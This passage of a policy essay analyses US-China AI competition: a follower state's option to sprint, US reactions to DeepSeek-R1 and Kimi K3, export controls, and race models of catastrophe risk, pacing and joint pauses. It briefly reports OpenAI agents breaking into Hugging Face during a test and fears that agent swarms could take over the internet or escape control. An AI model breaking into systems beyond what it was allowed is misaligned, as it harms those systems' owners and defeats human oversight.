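Relying on a single indicator is risky. A state that watched only OpenAI's pretraining loss might have started a sprint in November 2026, even though broader measures of capability had stayed on trend.

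The follower could limit the damage from false alarms by sprinting in stages. At the first sign, it could buy more chips and put more analysts on the question. If several independent signs agreed, it could start moving chips from companies to one project, and cut off ordinary services only later. But each stage takes time, and the prepared case above had only eight months to spare.

### Whether China is hedging

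China's official press has begun to discuss a very fast takeoff. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers may take the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

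The article didn't call for slowing down, and neither did a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The commentary treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that the answer was faster governance, not refusing to develop AI (钟 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). In September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

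A government that fears an intelligence explosion might prepare to sprint, or it might prefer to regulate AI and negotiate. These statements don't show which course China would take or what its leaders privately believe, and preparations would be better evidence.

An essay by Yang Jianlei in another Party journal discusses following more directly (红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)). Yang lists China's strengths as abundant power, a complete range of industries and a "new whole-nation system" that can concentrate resources on important fields. Yang names advanced training chips as a bottleneck, but considers China's habit of "following-style innovation" a deeper worry and wants the country to move from following to leading. The essay is one of three the journal commissioned from scholars, so it is evidence that the Party press allows criticism of following, but not that Beijing has abandoned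 the strategy.

Companies have been much more explicit about self-improvement. In September Zhipu announced a plan to raise about HK$39 billion and spend about 60 percent of it, or roughly $3 billion, on its next generation of models, "fully self-training" and computing (华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*). By "fully self-training" Zhipu means that each new model learns in environments the previous one built, while AI also produces training data and improves the software the models run on. Zhipu said it was raising the money early because computing power takes time to go from contract to use. It is in effect paying a kind of premium for the option to sprint, though for its own commercial reasons.

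The first results are modest. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of moving a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese chips, and within two weeks the system was processing 3.2 times as much text as it had at first (吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*). Zhipu founder Tang Jie called this the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement and said the full version was still far off. People still set the goals and review every risky change. In November, Tang described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

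Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But in June he called AI a long-term game whose second half had only just begun, and said he wanted to build a lasting organisation for AGI in China (黄 (2026), in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会*). Interest extends beyond these two companies. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies on how AI might improve itself without human intervention.

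Some researchers feel they have no choice but to keep working. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote on his personal blog that slacking off would not save his job, because other companies' models would replace him anyway. He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He was speaking for himself, not for DeepSeek or Beijing.

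The evidence on computing power also concerns companies. Alibaba has announced $53 billion of spending on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and ByteDance reportedly plans to invest $23 billion in 2026, much of it for AI (ORF America's *Behind the Billions*). A government could treat the companies' chips as a reserve if it had the legal power and a practical plan to pool them. The spending is not evidence of such a plan, or of a separate state stockpile, since both companies need computing power to serve their many customers.

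China therefore has several parts of a sprint option, whether or not its government planned to have one. It has electricity, and teams that regularly train models near the frontier. Its biggest weakness is chips, which take the longest to replace. A state that wanted to be able to sprint next year would probably have stocked up on Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed it.

### How the option looks to the leader

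A leader may not be able to tell a follower's preparations for a sprint from the start of one. Powered data centres, stocks of chips and a law for pooling them are useful for both. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories become much more secure. A leader that accepts this will worry about what China could do, even while China is only following. It may tighten chip controls, which makes the option to sprint more expensive, or speed up its own work, which leaves China less time to use that option.

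The sprint itself could be even more dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI because it assumes that rivals will accept lasting inferiority "rather than move to prevent it" (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a discussion of their proposal, adds that a state about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war. Both arguments mainly concern a leader's bid for superintelligence, but an American government could react the same way to a Chinese sprint that looked likely to succeed.

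One reply is that most of the preparations have ordinary uses. A country that wants AI in its factories needs data centres and engineers anyway, and the leader has long expected China to build them. This argument is stronger for power stations and cloud computing than for a secret facility with no customers or a law that lets the state seize chips.

The follower could also show its restraint by leaving its chips spread among many companies, announcing in advance what would make it pool them, and letting outsiders check that nobody was doing an unusually large training run. RAND's strategy for the United States includes developing the technology to verify agreements of this kind. But every safeguard that gives the leader more warning also slows the sprint. If undoing the safeguards took three months, the prepared state in the example would have five months to spare instead of eight.

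## How the United States reacted to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Following is easiest when the leader doesn't react to a follower that gets close. A leader that feels threatened may spend more, cut off chips or restrict access to its models, so a follower's success can make it harder to keep up. DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, both Chinese models, surprised Americans enough to show how the United States reacts.

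### What R1 cost

DeepSeek released its base model, V3, in December 2024. It then used reinforcement learning to teach V3 to reason through problems, much as OpenAI had done with o1, and released the result as R1 on 20 January 2025.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but journalists presented it in headlines as the cost of catching up with OpenAI.

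DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the second stage only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The main training used 512 chips for about twelve days, and the whole stage cost $294,000, excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

The company had spent far more than these sums. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. The famous $6 million is less than half a percent of that server spending, though High-Flyer also used the chips for trading.

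Sceptics made mistakes too. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 took because the figure would reveal how many chips it owned. The figure turned out to be about 5 percent of what V3 had needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had guessed better, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap".

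Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was normal. The cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was perhaps as good as American models from a year earlier would have been with half their training budget. DeepSeek should therefore have needed about an eighth of what those models cost. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that meant $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million.

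*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a comparison more favourable to DeepSeek. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, on better chips, and performed no better, but Llama was unusually inefficient. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that its efficiency fitted an existing trend. The efficiency was surprising because a Chinese laboratory had achieved it.

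### The panic of January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025. The $593 billion loss was the largest any company had suffered in a day, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. The shares rose nearly 6 percent in Frankfurt the next day, and CSIS reported in early March that they had mostly recovered.

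When Nvidia's shares fell, V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week. DeepSeek was now getting more publicity because its free app had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. Patel and colleagues took a rise in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 as a sign that DeepSeek's models were increasing demand for chips.

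### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model (SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026)). K3 ranked among the world's top three models in Moonshot's own tests (Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026)). Amodei and others had not expected a Chinese model this close to the frontier for another six months.

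*China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) said the American lead was gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Both compared only models already on sale, although Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The estimate based on Epoch AI's index still put K3 four to five months behind, and by December the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was wide again.

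Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, less than the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5 but far more than the $0.87 DeepSeek charged for V4. So the argument over K3 was more about where its abilities came from than about its price. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and using restricted chips. Moonshot denied using American models to train K3, according to Egypt Independent.

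Neither accusation would explain everything Chinese laboratories achieved that summer. In June the delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Gordon that this would have been inconceivable in October 2022, when the chip controls began.

Markets reacted less to Kimi K3 than they had to R1. On the day after the announcement, Nvidia was down only 1.2 percent by early afternoon in New York. The chip maker TSMC fell 7 percent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9 percent, but a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, lost almost 30 percent. Investors seem to have worried more about which companies would win customers than about whether AI would still need chips.

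American companies and officials responded to the two models in four ways: speeding up their own AI development, denying China inputs for AI development, copying China's openness, and trying to slow down or negotiate.

### Running faster

On 27 January 2025 President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it an "impressive model" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases (Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector*). OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but this is poor evidence of a speed-up because Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January.

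Much of the spending was also planned too early to be a response to R1. Microsoft announced on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, one day after R1's release, but they must have begun arranging a project of that size earlier.

Spending kept rising after R1. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the biggest technology companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027. That estimate predates K3, so K3 can't have caused it.

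Amodei's essay suggests how R1 could have raised spending even if it had frightened no one. If a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, a company can save half the money or spend it all on a better model. Companies usually choose the better model, and may even increase their budgets, because more capable models are worth so much. American laboratories could use DeepSeek's published methods in this way.

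American companies were also competing with one another, and their revenue was growing quickly. Chinese competition may have added some urgency, but there is no good evidence that R1 or K3 caused American spending to rise.

### Denying chips

American chip policy did not steadily tighten as China got closer.

| Date | What happened | China's legal access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced chips | Tighter |
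| October 2023 | It bans the H800, a chip Nvidia had adapted to the first rules | Tighter |
| Mid-January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which limits chip exports to most of the world | Tighter, especially abroad |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
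| May 2025 | It drops the diffusion rule just before companies have to comply | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| January 2026 | A federal rule sets conditions for such sales, including a limit on volume | Looser, with limits |
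| May 2026 | Officials restate that Chinese companies' data centres abroad need licences | Unchanged |
| July 2026 | Moonshot announces K3 | |
| November 2026 | The US restricts large-scale rentals abroad | Tighter |

DeepSeek had benefited from a flaw in the first controls. According to CSIS, the 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections without reducing the processing power. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't fix it until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips sold before the fix, so R1's success was weak evidence about whether the stricter rules worked.

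The licence requirement for the H20 is the measure most likely to have been a reaction to R1. Amodei called for a ban in his essay, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) asked for "smarter export controls" a week later. But officials under President Biden had already considered restricting the H20, so R1 probably made an existing proposal more urgent. The administration reversed its decision within about three months.

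For Washington, the reversal was partly a bargain to get China to resume exporting rare-earth magnets. Nvidia was also arguing that every chip it could not sell to China created demand for Huawei. R1 gave opponents of the controls another argument. Two days after Nvidia's shares crashed, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress by encouraging efficiency.

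A year after DeepSeek released R1, American rules allowed China to buy better chips than at the time of the release, but the Chinese government held up the purchases.

The response to K3 was tougher, but it also drew on older plans. By May 2026 the White House had published its memorandum on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against the practice. In June, weeks before K3, American officials briefly disrupted access to Anthropic's strongest models for some foreign users.

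The abandoned diffusion rule would already have limited some of the rented computing that the November rule covers. K3 may still have affected the timing and details. Thailand, where Moonshot had allegedly used restricted chips, is one of the five countries for which exporters now need new licences.

Washington could also restrict Chinese models in the United States, a possibility Chow lists among the questions K3 raised. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said American laboratories were "clearly worried", and that otherwise their leaders would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Mozilla campaigns for open models, so Krikorian is not neutral.

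### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Amodei's essay argued that R1 made chip controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a time, and might extend that lead by using AI to build better AI.

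Amodei argued that R1 did not show that the export controls had failed, because their purpose was never to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before K3, turned this into a plan in which the US government would stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and act against distillation. The United States might then "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would be a 4- to 16-fold gap in effective compute if that doubles every six months. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

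Anthropic also argues for a longer lead on safety grounds. It expects companies in a close race to test models less before releasing them, and governments to avoid regulating them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on making its AI safe.

Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies, which would weaken its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at how Amodei treats evidence. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, so R1 did not change his mind. It is also hard to see which Chinese model would have, since a weak one would have suggested that the controls worked, and he took a strong one as a reason to tighten them. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, summarised his message as a call not to fear DeepSeek, but to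 strengthen the restrictions just in case.

Commenters under a LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China might steal the first superhuman models almost immediately, so a chip shortage would not leave the United States as the only country with them. The reply was that China would still lack the computing power to run enough copies. Chip controls would then limit how much China could do with a stolen model, which is a weaker result than Amodei promised.

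The programmer Willison (2025) complained that Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* never mentioned that DeepSeek releases its weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that openness was mostly a red herring because customers care about how good a model is. Anthropic later wrote in its paper that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release. Within ten weeks, Moonshot and Alibaba had both announced open-weight flagship models.

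Amodei's position has unexpected support from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is some evidence against the idea that export controls help Chinese laboratories overall, though it doesn't show that the controls could produce a two-year lead.

### Copying the follower

The clearest case of R1 changing an American company's behaviour is OpenAI's return to releasing open-weight language models. On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

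The change did not extend to the most advanced models. OpenAI kept its best models closed, and Meta was moving away from open release by 2026. American laboratories copied DeepSeek's methods more readily than its openness. CSIS reports that they were soon adapting its new techniques, which made it less costly for the leader, too, to follow others' advances.

### Slowing down or negotiating

R1 did not lead to a pause or a treaty. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was sceptical of cooperation with China. He thought agreements might make things 10 percent safer and were worth having for that reason, but he thought only compelling evidence of danger would persuade both countries to hold back.

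K3 made it harder to persuade Washington to slow AI development. Axios wrote that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China sped up, but looser rules could allow the release of dangerous models.

Diplomacy increased in 2026, including the July talks on distillation and American calls to slow development, which Beijing rejected in September. That month, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported on preparations for Xi Jinping to visit Washington. But the debate it describes was about the risks of AI itself, as were American companies' autumn proposals to limit the pace of frontier progress. K3 may have given Washington another reason to talk to Beijing, but probably not the main one.

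### Getting close without provoking the leader

These two cases suggest that a follower can get close to the leader without making the leader's laboratories work much faster, because they were already working about as fast as their money and chips allowed. A more likely result is that the follower loses access to chips and models. That loss was brief after R1 but more serious after K3, and Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing would slow its releases.

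China also had unusual bargaining power in 2025, because it controlled minerals that American industry needed and Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back. A smaller follower would have neither advantage, so a restriction like the April 2025 one might stay in force.

A follower seems to provoke the leader through publicity as well as ability. DeepSeek's V3 impressed specialists but barely moved markets, while R1 set off a panic after its app became popular. A state could attract less attention by not releasing its best models abroad, but it would then lose the foreign users and developers that open release brings, and most of its chance to push down the leader's prices.

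## Whether following makes an AI race less dangerous

An AI race could harm people everywhere if an AI escapes human control or a state goes to war to stop a rival. Whether following reduces that danger depends on what the follower would otherwise have done. If it would have raced, following takes some pressure off the leader. But if it would have stayed out of AI development, following adds another developer of powerful AI and gives the leader a reason to hurry.

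### How a close follower affects the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

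Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. An advantage of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

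Suppose Δ is 0.1 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The follower would therefore cut its precautions and overtake. It stops gaining from overtaking only when the leader has cut its own safety level to 0.2. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

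| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close follower) | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 (distant follower) | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation only the follower's matters. A state that doubts AGI will be decisive should have low enmity, because it doesn't expect to lose much by coming second. The leader could then be fairly careful even with that state close behind, but only if the leader believed the follower's enmity was low. An American government convinced that China was racing would act as if China's enmity were high.

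Only the nearest competitor matters in this model, and each leading American company's nearest competitor is another American company. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. China's decision to follow may therefore do little to make American companies more careful while they are racing one another. China's lag would matter much more if those companies agreed to slow down.

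Knowing the gap in capability can also increase the danger. For two teams with maximum enmity, when capability matters as much as precautions, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows how capable any team is and 67 percent if everybody does. With three teams and full information, it is 75 percent, so the risk would fall by 8 percentage points if one team dropped out.

### The follower's own accidents

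In the race model, the team that comes second never finishes its own AI, but a fast follower does, and its AI can also cause a disaster. Gan's simulations of a takeoff include this danger. In each simulated month, using a model of a given capability can cause a catastrophe, and so can training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both risks. The follower starts six months behind the leader and builds up safety knowledge half as fast.

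If the leader developed AI alone and at full speed, the chance of catastrophe during its takeoff would be 75 percent. That figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the differences between simulations are more informative than the levels. Adding the follower raises the chance to 80 percent if the danger ends when the leader completes its takeoff, and to 99 percent if the follower goes on to complete its own. The leader's speed is the same in all three cases, so the increases come entirely from the follower's own accidents rather than from pressure on the leader.

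Most of the added danger therefore comes after the leader has finished. The lower figure holds only if the leader makes the follower's AI safe or stops its development, which Gan calls a "defensive intervention". The follower might see such an intervention as very similar to the domination it hoped to avoid.

A follower can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A model trained on a stronger model's answers to programming problems learns to program, but may not learn to refuse dangerous requests. If the follower releases the model's parameters, anyone can retrain it to remove whatever refusals it has.

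Safety methods can spread between countries too. When Martin Chorzempa described Chinese laboratories as fast followers, he included their building on American safety work. In Gan's model, sharing safety methods helps much more if the leader has taken time for safety research. When both countries develop AI at full speed and both finish, giving the follower the leader's rate of safety learning lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the leader pauses for a year to do safety research, the same change lowers the risk from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower instead keeps its slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent.

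### The call to slow down

Whether a leader can risk such caution became an urgent question in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not a halt. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

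Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed stopping because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also wanted to keep export controls while negotiating with China.

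*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said an AI moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. His remark suggests that a close follower makes caution harder to defend politically, although politicians who already dislike regulation may find China a convenient reason to oppose it.

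*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought analysis, argues that America's real advantage is computing power, not its lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

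If China put half its compute into AI research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China. Parrack adds that slowing down might cause little overall delay, because accidents had already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

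Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the Chinese laboratory in the comparison had half of China's compute, pooling would halve the American laboratory's compute advantage to 1.75 times. By the square-root rule that roughly matches Parrack's estimate, the American laboratory's research would then be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's. Pacing would still be possible, but with much less room for error.

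### Safer at home, more dangerous abroad

How the leader slows down matters as well as how much. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed several rules for American companies. Gan simulated similar rules with a follower that keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Starting with the leader's AI | Starting with the follower's AI | Chance if both countries finish |
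|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The first three columns of percentages assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding. Without a follower, the cap on monthly risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a follower, the cap raises it to 97 percent, because the leader slows most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up with the leader and has very powerful AI but weaker safety knowledge.

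That is a problem for Lifland and colleagues, whose best guess at an ideal system is a maximum level of risk that outside assessors enforce. But they want domestic rules to grow into an international agreement, and Gan's follower never slows down voluntarily. Limits on research compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

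### The gap if the leader slowed

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the size of the gap if the United States slowed down matters more than the present lag. They divide China's AI capabilities into home-grown ones, which come from its own chips, talent and data, and ones it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and American models that help with research. If the leader slows, the follower keeps the first kind but gradually runs out of new things to copy.

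A simplified version of Gan's model shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, and the follower copies a fixed share of the gap each month on top of its own research. If both sides progress steadily, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap copied each month

In this made-up example, all three followers start 60 points, or six months, behind the leader. The leader then halves its speed to 5 points a month.

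| Follower's own research, points a month | Share of the gap copied each month | Lag before | Lag after the leader slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | 6 months | Settles at 4.5 months |
| 4 | 10% | 6 months | Settles at 2 months |
| 6 | 6.7% | 6 months | Follower overtakes after about 2 years |

The first two followers eventually slow to the leader's pace. Lifland and colleagues expect something similar of China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Gwern's bear case, in which Chinese laboratories mostly chase results that others have already achieved, also implies a slowdown. But even a dependent follower closes much of its gap with the leader before it slows.

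Nobody knows which row of the table best describes China. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge denies that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. If that is right, China is more like the third follower. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation may contribute a lot, and they focus on it because the United States could do something about it.

The compute figures also differ widely. The follower in Gan's main case does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, a figure derived from assumptions about its lag and catch-up time. Parrack's ratio implies that a Chinese laboratory has 29 percent of an American one's compute. Under the square-root rule, its own research would be about 53 percent as fast at equal capability. Gan's results imply that if the leader stopped, such a follower, starting six months behind,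 would catch up in six to eight months instead of twelve. A one-year American pause would then be too long to preserve the lead.

### Pausing together

A joint pause would avoid this problem, because the follower would stop too. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause of 24 months with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but the chance is still 79 percent if both countries finish.

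Each country would have to trust that the other was not cheating, and this gets harder with time. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program could progress faster the later it started. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

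An agreement is easier to sustain when the follower depends on copying, because the follower has little to copy once the leader stops and so takes longer to catch up. If copying provided 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, the agreement would last only 2.5 months. If the follower copied nothing, the two countries could not sustain an agreement. These durations depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

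The follower may not want such an agreement. Following appeals to a state that expects to catch up later, whereas a pause would keep it in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The Chinese experts Qi quotes see both sides of the American pacing debate as trying to contain China, and such a threat might confirm their suspicion.

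### Sabotage by a follower

A follower that no longer expects to catch up may try to stop the leader. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described such a standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with attacks on data centres.

A follower's temptation to attack depends on how likely it thinks a rival is to gain a decisive lead. Suppose such a lead would cost the follower 400 percent of one year's GDP, sabotage has an even chance of preventing that loss, and retaliation would cost 100 percent. If the follower puts the chance of a decisive lead at 10 percent, sabotage saves it an expected 20 percent of GDP, far less than retaliation would cost. At 60 percent, the expected saving rises to 120 percent and sabotage becomes worthwhile.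 These numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning, a sudden acceleration in AI progress could lead a patient follower to attack without any change in its goals.

A short lag therefore makes the follower less desperate but gives the leader less time for precautions. The threat of sabotage might also persuade the leader to go slowly, but only if the follower knows roughly what the leader is doing. Leading laboratories can keep important results secret for months. A follower could start a war by mistaking ordinary progress for a bid for dominance, and a leader could start one by thinking the follower had begun to sprint when it was only preparing to.

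### When following lowers the risk

The judgements below compare a follower with the same state racing to be first, and then with the same state staying out of frontier development.

| Lag | Source of the follower's progress | Takeoff | Risk compared with racing | Risk compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more | Mostly copying | Slow | Lower | Slightly higher |
| A few months | Mostly copying | Slow | Lower, especially if the leader slows down | Higher, but less so if the follower copies safeguards |
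| A few months | Mostly its own research | Slow | Only slightly lower | Higher |
| Any | Either | Fast | Lower only until the follower sprints or attacks | Higher, and hard to predict |

Following reduces danger most when the leader uses the extra time to make AI safer. If the leader's companies keep racing one another, a follower's restraint helps much less.

China is a few months behind the United States, and its progress comes from both copying and its own research. American restrictions on chips and distillation can slow China now, which would give a cautious leader more time. But if the restrictions push China to replace copying with its own research over several years, a later American slowdown would slow China less, and a joint pause would be harder to sustain.
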